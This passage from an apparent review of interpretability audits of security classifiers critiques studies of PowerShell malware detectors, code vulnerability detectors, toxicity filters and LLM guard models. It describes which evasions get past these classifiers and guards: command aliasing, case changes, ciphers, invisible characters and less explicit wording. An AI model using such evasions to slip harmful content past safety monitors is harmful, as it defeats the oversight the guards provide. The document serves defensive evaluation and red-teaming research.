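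The other inconsistency is that Fetterman lists the same four heads for the "Top-5" route and the "H2-free" route, whose name implies that it leaves out L12H2. The routes can't be identical, because one flipped about 78 labels and the other 87. The Top-5 route probably also included L12H2, which Fetterman left off the list by mistake. This has little effect on the conclusions, but someone trying to reproduce the Top-5 result would have to guess which heads to patch.

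### What Llama has in common with Foundation-Sec

In Llama, L0H11 was again the most frequent early detector, appearing in 14 of 18 discovery pairs, and Layer 12 was again the strongest later layer. The top three heads in Llama's main route were L12H28, L12H4 and L12H3, only two of which were among Foundation-Sec's four main heads.

Fetterman concludes that security training reused an existing route for detecting malicious PowerShell and concentrated it in fewer heads, rather than building a new detector. Reuse is well supported, especially as the models are siblings, but concentration is less so. On a subset of 74 pairs, patching the minimal route flipped 24 labels in Foundation-Sec and 11 in Llama, and Llama needed a broader bundle of heads to reach 36. But Llama's average margin on malicious scripts was 8.15, against 3.75 for Foundation-Sec, so a patch has to shift the margin much further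 to flip one of Llama's labels. Patching the minimal route lowered Llama's margin by 4.9 points, which is more than Foundation-Sec's average margin, so the smaller number of flips is weak evidence that Llama's route is more diffuse.

### The rewrite benchmark

To test robustness, Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts that the classifier had labelled correctly, without changing their behaviour. He accepted a rewrite only if it passed an automatic or manual check and kept features such as web addresses, command targets and arguments. The benchmark has three tiers: direct rewrites such as alias substitution, reconstructive rewrites that assemble a command or string at run time, and case rewrites.

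| Rewrite | Variants | Foundation-Sec misses | Llama misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: alias for Invoke-WebRequest | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Direct: indirect call to DownloadString | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Direct: all others | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstructive: Invoke-Expression assembled from parts | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Reconstructive: all others | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Case: alternating capitals in Invoke-Expression | 4 | 4 | 0 |
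| Case: lower-case Invoke-Expression | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case: short alias of Invoke-Expression | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Case: all others | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 153 | 19 | 0 |

All 19 misses came from 26 variants covering six kinds of rewrite. The other 127 variants caused none. On the scripts in this sample, a few specific changes reliably defeat Foundation-Sec, but obfuscation in general does not.

The samples are small. Four misses in four trials give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 100%, since a rewrite with a true miss rate of 40% would still be missed in all four trials about 2.6% of the time ($0.4^4 \approx 0.026$). Llama's result of no misses in four trials gives an interval of 0% to 60%. Both intervals also assume that the variants are independent, which is doubtful when they come from similar scripts. Fetterman describes the misses as counterexamples and priorities for red-teaming,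 not as estimates of how often real attackers would succeed.

Llama's clean record may also be due to a bias towards the label "malicious". Fetterman found this pattern in an earlier test of Llama 3 8B, an older relative of the Llama in the circuit study. That model caught essentially all of the malicious scripts, but only 78% of its alerts were correct. With 500 scripts in each class, that means about 140 false alarms, or 28% of the benign scripts.

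The newer Llama seems to lean the same way, though less strongly. On the 74 comparison pairs, Foundation-Sec labelled every script correctly and Llama labelled 95.3% correctly. Fetterman attributes the difference of seven scripts to benign scripts that Llama flagged. Llama's margins are also larger, so a rewrite that lowers both models' margins equally can get a malicious script past Foundation-Sec but not Llama. If a rewrite lowered the margin by 5 points in both models, an average malicious script would fall from 8.15 to 3.15 in Llama, which would still block it, and from 3.75 to −1.25 in Foundation-Sec, which would let it through. A fairer comparison would first adjust the thresholds until both models raised false alarms equally often, as Fomin did for guards.

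Different thresholds probably don't explain the whole gap between the models. If thin margins were the only problem, the misses should be spread across many kinds of rewrite, but they are concentrated in a few. For example, the case rewrites that also changed the structure of a call to the short alias left substantial positive margins. I therefore expect a matched comparison to shrink the gap without closing it.

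The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation. If the 74 pairs had already passed the filter for correct labels, Foundation-Sec's perfect score would be a result of how Fetterman selected them. He also measured accuracy with one prompt and counted the 19 misses with another, so the two numbers do not describe the same classifier at the same setting. The claim that Foundation-Sec is both more accurate and more brittle may well still be true.

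### Evidence that other components outvote

Fetterman then examined the classifier's internal activity on the malicious scripts it had missed. The Layer 12 heads still responded when the alias replaced Invoke-WebRequest, but the MLP blocks before Layer 13 turned the overall signal from malicious to benign. When a script assembled Invoke-Expression from parts, the attention heads again responded, but a competing signal from the MLP blocks in Layers 0 to 12 outweighed theirs. Patching the attention heads changed the label on all four missed variants.

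He describes this as a reversal of the evidence, which isn't quite accurate for most of these blocks. The MLP blocks in Layers 0 to 11 run before the Layer 12 heads, so they can't receive the heads' output and reverse it. They can only add a contribution in the opposite direction. In an invented example, the heads contribute +3 to the malicious score and the MLP blocks contribute +1 on the original script, for a total of +4. After the rewrite, the heads still contribute +3, but the MLP blocks contribute −5, for a total of −2. Only the Layer 12 MLP block could invert the heads' output before Layer 13.

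Fetterman's evidence fits outvoting better, since he attributes the effect to the MLP blocks of Layers 0 to 12 collectively and found no single block that explains it. Those are 13 of the network's 32 MLP blocks, so the fault is only roughly located and would be hard to repair by editing a single component.

Fetterman argues more convincingly that the different tokens produced by alternating capitals can't be the whole cause of the misses on the case rewrites. Both models use the same tokenizer, and Llama had no misses on the same text. He infers that the difference must lie in how training changed the MLP blocks. That inference is too strong, because training can also change the token vectors and the attention heads.

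### The proposed audit method

The study proposes a way to decide which command families to red-team first. The method needs the base model, the fine-tuned model and a set of ordinary malicious scripts, but no rewritten scripts or retraining.

The auditor first chooses a place in the network where the evidence for the decision can be read. Fetterman's patching experiments pointed to the residual stream just before Layer 13. The auditor then trains a linear probe, called the drift probe, on the base model. The probe uses the activation at that place to predict how much each key Layer 12 head pushes the model towards "malicious".

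Next, the auditor runs both models on the same scripts and applies the same probe to each. For a command family $F$ and a head $k$ with probe weights $w_k$, the drift is the average difference between the two readings:

$$d_{F,k} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F} w_k \cdot \big(h^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x)\big).$$

If $d_{F,k}$ is near zero, the fine-tuned model has kept the base model's representation of that family, as far as the probe can measure. A large value marks the family for closer inspection.

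The indicator-token sign test asks what role the suspicious command plays in each model. The auditor replaces the vectors of the command's tokens with the average vector of the whole vocabulary, which amounts to deleting the command without shortening the script, and records the change in the margin:

$$s_F = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F} \big(m(x_{\text{neutral}}) - m(x)\big).$$

A negative $s_F$ means the command was raising the malicious score, and a positive value means it was lowering it. The auditor looks for families where $s_F$ is negative in the base model but positive in the fine-tuned model, because the command has gone from raising the score to lowering it. Red-teamers then write behaviour-preserving variants for the families with a large drift or a changed sign.

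For Invoke-WebRequest, $s_F$ was +1.13 in Foundation-Sec and −1.60 in Llama. No other family had a large positive value in Foundation-Sec. This was also the family in which alias substitution caused four misses out of four. Fetterman presents it as a case the method would have caught before anyone rewrote a script.

### How good the two signals are

The drift probe predicted the contributions of the four heads well, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.87 on held-out malicious scripts. But the residual stream before Layer 13 is a sum that includes the output of each Layer 12 head. A probe trained to predict one term of a sum from the sum itself should do fairly well in any model, so the high correlations provide little evidence about robustness.

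Predicting how much a script's margin in Foundation-Sec depends on the Layer 12 heads is a harder test for the probe, which Fetterman fitted to Llama. The correlation was 0.41, so the probe accounted for about 17% of the variation between scripts. Fetterman accepts that this is too noisy for ranking individual scripts and recommends averaging over families. Averaging reduces random noise, but it won't correct the error if the probe is wrong about a whole family because training has rotated that family's representation.

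Foundation-Sec missed all four scripts in which an alias replaced "Invoke-WebRequest", even though the sign test showed that neutralising those words makes scripts look more malicious to the classifier. Fetterman attributes this to two opposing effects of the alias. In this account, the alias removes a command name that was lowering the score, but it also disrupts the stronger evidence from the rest of the script, such as the address and the arguments, and the second effect is larger.

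This explanation may be right, but the sign test does not measure the disruption that supposedly causes the miss. The test identified a family in which something had changed, but the sign, taken at face value, pointed in the wrong direction. Replacing the full command with the alias and patching the results would come closer to testing the explanation. It would also avoid the average vocabulary vector, which corresponds to no real token and may disturb the model in ways that an alias would not.

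Although the average change was +1.13, the margin rose for only 14 of the 19 scripts (73.7%). If each change were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least 14 of 19 would be positive about 3% of the time. That would be reasonable evidence for a family chosen in advance, but the test examined seven families.

Llama had the largest drop in the sign test, where its margin fell by 8.0 when Fetterman neutralised the DownloadFile command. It appears to rely very heavily on that command, which is a further difficulty for the broader explanation that Foundation-Sec depends on exact command names and Llama doesn't. Llama nevertheless had no misses in the benchmark. Dependence on a token leads to a miss only if a rewrite hides the token and the remaining margin is too small to keep the label.

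### What the sign test did not find

The family that the sign test flagged contained 4 of the 19 misses. Of the other 15 (79%), 13 involved Invoke-Expression or its short alias, and two involved an indirect call to DownloadString. A red team following the sign test and testing only Invoke-WebRequest would have found the alias problem but missed the larger weakness.

This is partly because the rule flags commands that have switched from raising the malicious score to lowering it. In the other families, the command still raised the score in Foundation-Sec, as expected. But if a classifier relies on a command name to recognise an attack, an attacker can try to evade it by hiding the name, even if the command's effect has not switched. The sign test therefore misses the most ordinary kind of shortcut. An auditor could use the same measurements to also flag families in which the drop is large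 compared with the starting margin. The patching results suggest that Invoke-Expression scripts often had small margins, so ranking by margin, which requires no access to activations, might also have flagged that family.

One correct flag is also not very surprising. Four of the seven families had at least one miss, if the two DownloadString misses count as one family, so a random pick would have had a 57% chance of choosing a family with a miss. The flag was somewhat better than chance, since every alias variant in the flagged family failed, but it is one success on one pair of models. The rule and the case that supports it also come from the same study. Fetterman lists tests on other security models as future work, and his claim ladder does not include the audit method.

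What the sign test can reasonably do is add to a red team's list of priorities. It can't justify removing a family from that list. It is cheap, since it needs only a few runs of each model on ordinary scripts, and it did find a strange change in one family that the accuracy figures would not have revealed. (Running the 153 rewrites would, of course, have revealed it as well.)

### The prompt fix

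Fetterman tested a possible prompt fix for these misses, an instruction to judge a script by its overall purpose and not by individual constructs. The instruction fixed all four Invoke-WebRequest misses but created new misses on rewrites of Invoke-Expression.

The results for the case rewrites are the most detailed. Leaving out those that involve the short alias, there were 43 variants:

| Case rewrite | Variants | Misses, original prompt | Misses, new prompt |
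|---|---|---|---|
| Invoke-Expression, alternating capitals | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Invoke-Expression, lower case | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| DownloadString, lower case | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| DownloadString, alternating capitals | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| All others | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 5 | 12 |

The new prompt removed four misses from one family but added seven among the case rewrites. Four of those seven were in a family that had previously passed every case rewrite. Llama had no misses with either prompt. The developer would have seen the known fault disappear and could easily have concluded that the classifier was safer.

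For a classifier of this kind, the prompt is as much a part of the product as the threshold. The results of a sign test or a patching experiment apply to the model under the prompt the analyst used. A red team following the flag on Invoke-WebRequest would have tested the one family that the new prompt had just repaired.

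## Circuit studies of vulnerability detectors and toxicity filters

In the PowerShell circuit, most of the evidence for an alarm came from something present in the script. A classifier could also raise an alarm because something is missing. A circuit study from May 2026 proposes that Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google, classifies C and C++ code this way. In this account, the model's main attention heads respond to signs of safe programming, such as a check that data fits in the memory reserved for it, and the model labels code vulnerable when those heads stay inactive.

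A classifier like that would flag safe code written in an unfamiliar style and pass dangerous code that contains irrelevant safety checks. The researchers describe both faults but did not test for either, so the only support for these predictions is the circuit evidence.

### Attention to safe code

The study used 472 code samples from PrimeVul, a dataset of functions from open-source projects. The researchers measured how concentrated each head's attention was on correctly labelled samples, using the largest attention weight and the entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. All five top-ranked heads had more concentrated attention on safe code than on vulnerable code. The attention of the top-ranked head, L5H2, peaked sharply on particular tokens in safe code and was flat on vulnerable code.

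This ranking measures where a head attends but doesn't measure its effect on the decision margin. Differences in code length could also produce the pattern. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over $N$ tokens gives each a weight of $1/N$. Tripling the length of the code therefore cuts the largest weight to a third and raises the entropy by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. *SecCodePRM* (2026) found that vulnerable examples in the main, unpaired part of PrimeVul can be three times as long as secure ones on average. Unless the researchers matched their samples for length, a head with fairly even attention would look like a safety detector even if it detected nothing related to safety.

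PrimeVul's labels add to the doubt. According to *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), which introduced the dataset, the benign class contains the repaired versions of vulnerable functions and every function that the same commits left unchanged. The dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions, so about 97% of the benign class must be functions that needed no repair. Many may contain no safety checks.

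Comparing L5H2's attention on vulnerable functions and their repaired versions could separate the two explanations with little effort. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) found that the repaired function is longer in 81.1% of PrimeVul's training pairs, since repairs often add code. L5H2's attention should therefore be sharper on the repaired version if it recognises safety checks, but usually flatter there if it responds to length.

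Research on other models is mixed. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) removed the effect of code length before probing eight code models, and the best linear probe separated vulnerable from safe functions with an AUROC of only 0.648, where 0.5 is guessing. The activations were more useful for identifying which of two paired versions was vulnerable. But *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites work in which language models failed to relate bounds checks to the operations they protect. If Gemma shares that weakness, irrelevant checks could well fool it, whichever heads are responsible.

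### What removing a layer can prove

The study's best-known numbers come from ablations. The researchers replaced the output of a whole layer with an average, or removed a smaller component, and counted how many labels stayed correct (in per cent):

| Component removed | Vulnerable code still detected | Safe code still labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Layer 6 | 27.7 | 94.6 |
| Layer 7 | 19.3 | 63.1 |
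| Layer 10 | 19.3 | 96.9 |
| Layer 11 | 6.0 | 64.9 |
| 20 neurons in Layer 7 | 50.6 | 94.1 |
| Head L0H2 | 61.5 | 95.1 |

The first row shows 100% because the researchers ran the ablations only on samples that the intact model had labelled correctly. The percentages fit a test set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe samples. If those 305 were all the samples it labelled correctly out of the 472, its accuracy was about 65%.

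Removing Layer 11 takes detection from 100% to 6%, which could mean that the layer detects vulnerabilities or that the model needs it to read C code or follow the instruction. The last column suggests that the damage was fairly general. Without Layer 11, the model flagged about 35% of the safe samples and only 6% of the vulnerable ones (assuming it always gave one of the two labels). Losing a vulnerability signal would explain the misses but not the false alarms. Layer 10 fits that explanation better, since removing it caused many misses and few false alarms. A useful control would be to ask the ablated model an unrelated question about the same code, such as whether it contains a loop.

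Removing 20 neurons is a much narrower intervention, and it still halved detection. The researchers had chosen these neurons because they were more active on vulnerable code. The study's best causal evidence therefore suggests that the model detects signs of danger, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it relies mainly on the absence of signs of safety. The researchers also describe the model's default inconsistently, first as "vulnerable" when it finds no safe patterns, and then as "safe" until Layer 11 signals a flaw.

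Only one of the five supposed safety detectors, L0H2, is in the list of ablations. Removing it caused the model to miss 38% of the vulnerable code. If the researchers set the head to zero, this result contradicts their account, because disabling a safety detector should cause false alarms, not missed vulnerabilities. If they replaced its output with an average over mostly safe code, they may have added a safety signal to the vulnerable samples, which would fit their account. A more direct test would copy L5H2's activation from vulnerable code into a run on safe code and check whether the model raises an alarm.

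The study also patched average activations from safe code into runs on vulnerable code. Patching Layer 14 had the largest effect, flipping a little over 45% of the labels, while patching any of Layers 0 to 9 flipped fewer than 20%. Patching Layer 7 therefore had little effect, although ablation had shown that layer to be nearly indispensable. Plausibly, Layer 7 is necessary for processing the code, but the label is determined several layers later.

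The claim that detection uses only 16% of the model is weaker still. It comes from counting active nodes (1,597 of 9,944) on one buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. An active node may be irrelevant to the label, and only a faithfulness test could show that the active nodes are enough to produce it.

### From locating a fault to repairing it

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a method for finding a circuit and then searching it for the components that cause errors. They studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes three-letter acronyms. After using patching to find the attention heads responsible for the last letter, they generated 1,000 examples that the model got wrong and measured each head's contribution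 to the errors. When the right answer was A or S, one head consistently pushed the model towards Q. They left fixing the errors to future work.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tried to repair toxicity filters, which are security classifiers that label text as toxic or non-toxic. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each of two datasets. Jigsaw contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains GPT-3-generated statements about 13 minority groups. The revised version of the study adds Llama Guard 2, a much larger guard model from Meta.

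Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked a classifier by using its gradients to find small word substitutions that change the label in either direction. They then set each attention head's output to zero in turn. A head is crucial if removing it increases the classifier's error on ordinary text, and vulnerable if removing it reduces the error on perturbed text that had fooled the classifier. They propose leaving the most vulnerable heads switched off, with no retraining.

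| Classifier | Most crucial head | Accuracy lost on ordinary text without it (points) | Most vulnerable head | Accuracy gained on perturbed text without it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | L9H5 | 5.0 | L9H5 | 50.5 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | L6H1 | 11.6 | L6H1 | 70.4 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | L11H2 | 0.6 | L9H5 | 23.6 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | L4H1 | 0.5 | L6H1 | 23.5 |
| Llama Guard 2, ToxiGen | L13H18 | 4.0 | L1H29 | 37.3 |

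In both Jigsaw classifiers, the crucial head and the vulnerable head are the same, although the paper's conclusion still says they are different. The repair is less attractive when they are the same. The abstract reports a 70-point gain with a loss of no more than 0.6 points of ordinary accuracy, but RoBERTa lost 11.6 points on a balanced test when L6H1 was removed. Llama Guard 2 shows the clearest separation on ToxiGen, with no overlap between its ten most crucial and ten most vulnerable heads.

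The gains should also be compared with a baseline. The perturbed test sets contain only successful attacks, so accuracy on them starts near zero, and random guessing would raise it to 50%. (RoBERTa's accuracy across all the Jigsaw comments was far from zero, since the attack succeeded on only 32.6% of them.) In Llama Guard 2, removing any one of six heads restored at least 20 points, yet removing the top three together restored less than removing the first alone. Many of the perturbed examples probably lie so close to the threshold that quite different disturbances push them back across it.

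García-Carrasco and colleagues avoided zero ablation because it can give misleading results. This is a good reason to doubt zeroing a head as evidence of its normal role. It is a weaker objection to switching the head off as a repair, because the released classifier would always run that way and an auditor could test it in that state.

### False alarms or misses

An average gain in accuracy doesn't show which errors the repair removed. Furniturewala and Zubiaga provide the data to find out, because they switched off the top two vulnerable heads and measured the effect on test sets with different shares of toxic text. If $q$ is the toxic share, the overall change in accuracy is

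$$\Delta(q) = q\,\Delta_{\text{toxic}} + (1-q)\,\Delta_{\text{non-toxic}}.$$

For RoBERTa on perturbed Jigsaw comments, the gain was 87.06 points at $q=0.1$ and 9.90 points at $q=0.9$. Solving the two equations gives a gain of about 97 points on non-toxic comments and 0.3 points on toxic ones. The same calculation for the other classifiers gives these changes in accuracy, in points:

| Classifier | Ordinary toxic | Ordinary non-toxic | Perturbed toxic | Perturbed non-toxic |
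|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | −21 | +1 | 0 | +74 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | −41 | +3 | 0 | +97 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | −2 | +1 | +14 | +34 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | +1 | −3 | +40 | +26 |

These estimates also reproduce the published results at toxic shares of 30%, 50% and 70% to within a point.

On Jigsaw, the repair fixes false alarms caused by the attack but almost none of the misses. It also creates many new misses on ordinary toxic comments, so it would make a filter meant to stop toxic text worse. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude from the same measurements that the heads selectively detect toxic text, and switching off a toxicity detector makes a classifier call more text non-toxic. The 70-point gain is so large partly because only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments they attacked were toxic, which means that at least three-quarters of the successful attacks on RoBERTa must have produced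 false alarms.

RoBERTa's result on ToxiGen is much better, although its headline gain was only a third as large. Switching off two heads corrected about 40% of the misses caused by the attack and barely changed accuracy on ordinary text. This is the study's best evidence that locating a vulnerable component can lead to a useful repair.

### Differences between demographic groups

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also compared text about different groups of people. Switching off the two most vulnerable heads in the BERT Jigsaw classifier raised accuracy on perturbed comments by 90.0 points for those about Hindus and 49.7 points for those about Black people. Some heads appeared vulnerable only on text about particular groups. On ToxiGen, most heads in Layer 9 were vulnerable only on text about Asian and Mexican people, and on Jigsaw, L10H7 was specifically vulnerable on comments about bisexual people.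 Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret this as demographic bias built into the network's structure.

The differences in recovery may simply reflect each group's share of toxic comments. The Jigsaw repair helps almost exclusively with non-toxic comments, so a group with a smaller share of toxic comments will show a larger gain even if the heads treat every group alike. An auditor would need separate miss and false-alarm rates for each group to distinguish these explanations. The evidence for group-specific heads on ToxiGen is also weak. The attack on BERT produced 717 perturbed examples for the group analysis, or about 55 per group, and 144 heads across 13 groups make 1,872 combinations, some of which would stand out by chance.

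### Unseen attacks

To check that they had not overfitted the repair to their examples, Furniturewala and Zubiaga chose the vulnerable heads on one set of perturbed texts and tested the repair on another. The gains held to within about a point. But the same attack had produced both sets, so this did not test the repair against new attacks. They also did not rerun the attack on the repaired classifier, as a real attacker would. Turning off two heads would change the gradients, and the search might find other substitutions that work.

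Retraining is an alternative to suppression, or switching heads off. On Jigsaw, suppression matched or beat adversarial training, which exposes a model to gradient-based perturbations as it learns, but that comparison uses average accuracy, which hides the misses. On ToxiGen, where suppression did correct misses, adding perturbed examples to the training data worked better.

Circuit findings may be more useful for discovering new attacks than for patching classifiers against known ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, found that shortcuts located in four small guards also affected guards about ten times larger.

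## Using internal readings to diagnose why a classifier fails

Before repairing a classifier, a developer needs to know which stage failed. The network may never have extracted the relevant information from the input, or it may have extracted it but given it too little weight when choosing the label. Either fault can produce the same miss. Two audits from 2026 used internal activations to tell such faults apart, one in guards and the other in fake-speech detectors.

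### Unread and unenforced content

An attacker can try to get a harmful prompt past the guard by encoding it, for instance with a cipher or by inserting invisible characters. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, distinguish two reasons why this may work. The guard may fail to recover the harmful content, or it may label the prompt safe even though that content is present in its activations.

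Zhang and colleagues argue that these faults need different repairs. If the content is unread, more training on labels won't help, because the network contains nothing that a better decision rule could use. A developer could instead decode the prompt before the guard receives it. If the content is unenforced, the network already contains the evidence, and training on labels is the natural repair.

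They tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, another open guard, on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts about the same topics. Each prompt appeared in plain text and in 19 encodings. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate the harmful from the harmless prompts in plain text, then applied it unchanged to the guard's activations on the encoded versions. (A probe retrained on encoded prompts could succeed by using any surface difference between the two groups, whether or not the guard had decoded anything.) They took the guard's label from the same run. Crossing the two results gives four cells:

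| | Guard blocks the prompt | Guard lets the prompt through |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds harmful content | Blocked on content | Unenforced: decoded but not blocked |
| Probe finds no harmful content | Blocked without decoding, perhaps because of the format | Unread: never decoded |

If the probe is unreliable for an encoding, Zhang and colleagues call that encoding unmeasured and leave it out of the bottom row. Twelve of the 19 encodings are ciphers, and neither guard blocked more than 2% of the harmful prompts in any of them. The probe was unreliable for all 12, so the study has no diagnosis for the guards' largest failures.

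### Controls for length, surface features and memory

The harmful prompts average 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, so ranking prompts by length alone reaches an AUROC of 0.654. Because the encodings preserve this difference, a probe that responds to length can appear to detect harmful content in enciphered text that the guard hasn't decoded.

The usual significance test doesn't detect when a probe measures only prompt length instead of harm. It shuffles the labels of the encoded prompts many times and counts how often the probe's AUROC is as high with the shuffled labels as with the real ones. Shuffling breaks the link between length and harm, so a probe that measures only length will score higher with the real labels and pass. Zhang and colleagues' length-matched test shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length, which preserves the link in the shuffled data.

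A probe can also pick up surface features other than length. To estimate how much, Zhang and colleagues asked the language model underlying each guard to write out the decoded prompts. When the model recovered nothing from an encoding, they assumed that the guard had decoded nothing either and attributed the probe's performance on that encoding to surface features. They counted another encoding as measurable only if the probe's AUROC on it exceeded a floor of $\bar{A}_0 + 2s_0$, where $\bar{A}_0$ and $s_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the probe's AUROC on the encodings from which the model recovered nothing.

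The last control on the probe concerns memory. The encoded prompts are the same 200 prompts that trained the probe, so it could score well by recognising a prompt it had already seen. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the probe on half of the prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. The number of encodings that still looked measurable fell with each control:

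| Controls applied | Llama Guard 3 (of 19) | WildGuard (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual significance test | 17 | 12 |
| Length-matched test | 6 | 7 |
| Length-matched test and calibrated floor | 4 | 4 |
| All of the above, with held-out prompts | 3 | 4 |

These controls removed false positives. Llama Guard's underlying model recovered nothing from 12 encodings, and WildGuard's recovered nothing from 14. Assuming that guard training adds no decoding ability, at most seven encodings could have given a genuine reading for Llama Guard and five for WildGuard, so at least 10 of Llama Guard's first 17 results and seven of WildGuard's first 12 were false positives. Matching for length reduced the false positives to one for Llama Guard and three for WildGuard. The floor then reduced both to zero, but partly by construction, because the undecodable encodings set it.

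The study's most striking result on Llama Guard was a false positive. The probe seemed to find harmful content in 77 of 100 prompts written in a simple letter-shift cipher, while the guard blocked none of them. An auditor could easily have reported that the guard detected the harmful content internally but failed to block it. The result survived matching for length, and only the floor removed it. Zhang and colleagues warn that false positives in this kind of study typically combine a high decoding rate with a block rate of zero, and that this combination also looks the most worth publishing.

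The probe's memory of prompts also had a large effect on its scores. The highest reported AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845 with held-out prompts. When the encoding changed only the surface of the text, the probe scored 0.15 to 0.24 higher on prompts it had seen than on new ones at the same training size. On the undecodable encodings, the difference was at most 0.05, because the guard's activations no longer identified the prompt. The floor could not have exposed the memory problem, because Zhang and colleagues had calibrated it on encodings where it barely arises.

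The block rate needed its own control because each encoded prompt included a line naming the encoding, and a guard might react to that line alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore added the line to unencoded prompts. With one encoding, WildGuard blocked 44% of harmless unencoded prompts that included the line but only 25% of harmful encoded prompts. They withdrew the apparent rate of unenforced content for that encoding, 56 per 100, which had been the largest remaining. The line probably didn't cause the high block rate on harmless prompts, since WildGuard also blocked 45% of them without it.

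### How much unenforced content remains

After all these controls, Zhang and colleagues report unenforced content in both guards for one encoding, which interleaves text with invisible characters. Llama Guard missed 17 of 100 harmful prompts in this encoding, and WildGuard missed 29. The original probe found harmful content in all 17 of Llama Guard's misses and 23 of WildGuard's. With held-out prompts, these counts fell to averages of about 8 and 7.

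Those averages are above zero, but zero is the wrong comparison. The probe counts a prompt as decoded if it scores higher than 75% of the harmless prompts in the same encoding, so a quarter of harmless prompts would count as decoded too. If the missed prompts looked just like harmless ones inside the guard, the expected counts would be

$$0.25 \times 17 \approx 4 \ \text{(Llama Guard)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.25 \times 29 \approx 7 \ \text{(WildGuard)}.$$

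WildGuard's count is therefore about what the probe's threshold would produce by chance. Llama Guard's is roughly twice the chance level of 4, but its range across the random splits, from 2 to 16, includes that level. Zhang and colleagues treat the held-out counts as lower bounds because the weaker probe overlooks some content. That is reasonable, but it doesn't account for prompts that pass the threshold by chance. They also found that stricter thresholds reduced the counts, but not to zero. This is some evidence of a real signal, though those counts need a chance baseline too.

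The same figures suggest a different diagnosis for WildGuard. The probe found harmful content in roughly 80% or more of the prompts that WildGuard blocked, but in only about 23% of those it missed. In most of the missed prompts, the harmful content seems to be faint or absent at the place the probe reads, so the failure is closer to not detecting the content than to detecting it and not blocking the prompt.

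### Whether the guard uses the content

Even a count well above chance would show only a correlation, because Zhang and colleagues did not intervene on the direction their probe found. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), for example, a direction in one small language model predicted a behaviour significantly better than it did with shuffled labels, but intervening on the direction did not change the behaviour at all.

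*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives better evidence that a classifier's activations can contain information that its output does not reflect. The study examined guards that check the actions of AI agents, using pairs of recorded sessions with identical messages and an identical final action. The two sessions in each pair differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called, which made the call unsafe in one of them. The outputs of three guards ranked the unsafe session as riskier no more often than chance. A direction in the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, but the signal weakened towards the final layer, where the guard produces its label.

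As a control, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never called. The internal reading fell to near chance, so it can't come from the length or wording of the edit. The reading was slightly more accurate, at 98%, in the language models on which the guards were built, so the information may be left over from general training and have no connection to the guard's label.

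Jiao and Anderson built a classifier that reads the information directly, which should perform better if the information is present but unenforced. Across six benchmarks, their linear probe on a general-purpose model had an average macro-F1 (the average of performance on the safe and unsafe labels) of 80.7, against 62.3 for the best existing guard. But when they held each benchmark out of training, the probe scored 62.6 and the guard 61.1. Most of the probe's gain disappeared, much as Fomin's did on unfamiliar datasets.

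Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, ran a causal test. Guards flag harmful requests less often when the wording is less explicit, and an internal measure of harm in one guard, Qwen3Guard, also falls. For indirectly worded requests, Karne added the average difference between blunt and indirect wording to the guard's activations, leaving the text unchanged. Among requests that the protected model would answer, the share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A shift computed from harmless requests alone raised the share nearly as much. The guard therefore uses explicitness itself as a shortcut when deciding what to flag.

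This case also makes the choice of repair less straightforward than Zhang and colleagues suggest. The guard's internal reading of harm had weakened, so the fault lay at least partly in the representation. Yet when Karne trained the guard on labelled requests at several levels of explicitness, including harmless ones, the share of these requests it caught rose from 24% to 89%. Training on labels can change the earlier layers as well as the final decision. It may still be useless for a cipher that the guard can't decode, but an auditor shouldn't rule it out just because a probe detects little.

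### Threshold, readout or representation

The second audit, *Watching the Wrong Thing* (Gavin_Lee, 2026), divides a classifier into three parts and tries to repair each one. It tests nine hypotheses on two related fake-speech detectors, AASIST and SSL-AASIST. One person did the work and posted it on an online forum without peer review, so the results may be less reliable than their precision suggests.

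Both detectors turn about four seconds of audio into an embedding, a list of 160 numbers. A final linear layer, the readout, converts the embedding $z$ into a probability that the speech is genuine, and the detector accepts the clip if

$$\sigma(u^\top z + b) > \tau,$$

where $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability, $u$ and $b$ are the readout's weights and offset, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The detectors share the design of their later layers. Their main difference is at the front, where AASIST has fixed audio filters and SSL-AASIST has a pretrained speech model with about 300 million parameters.

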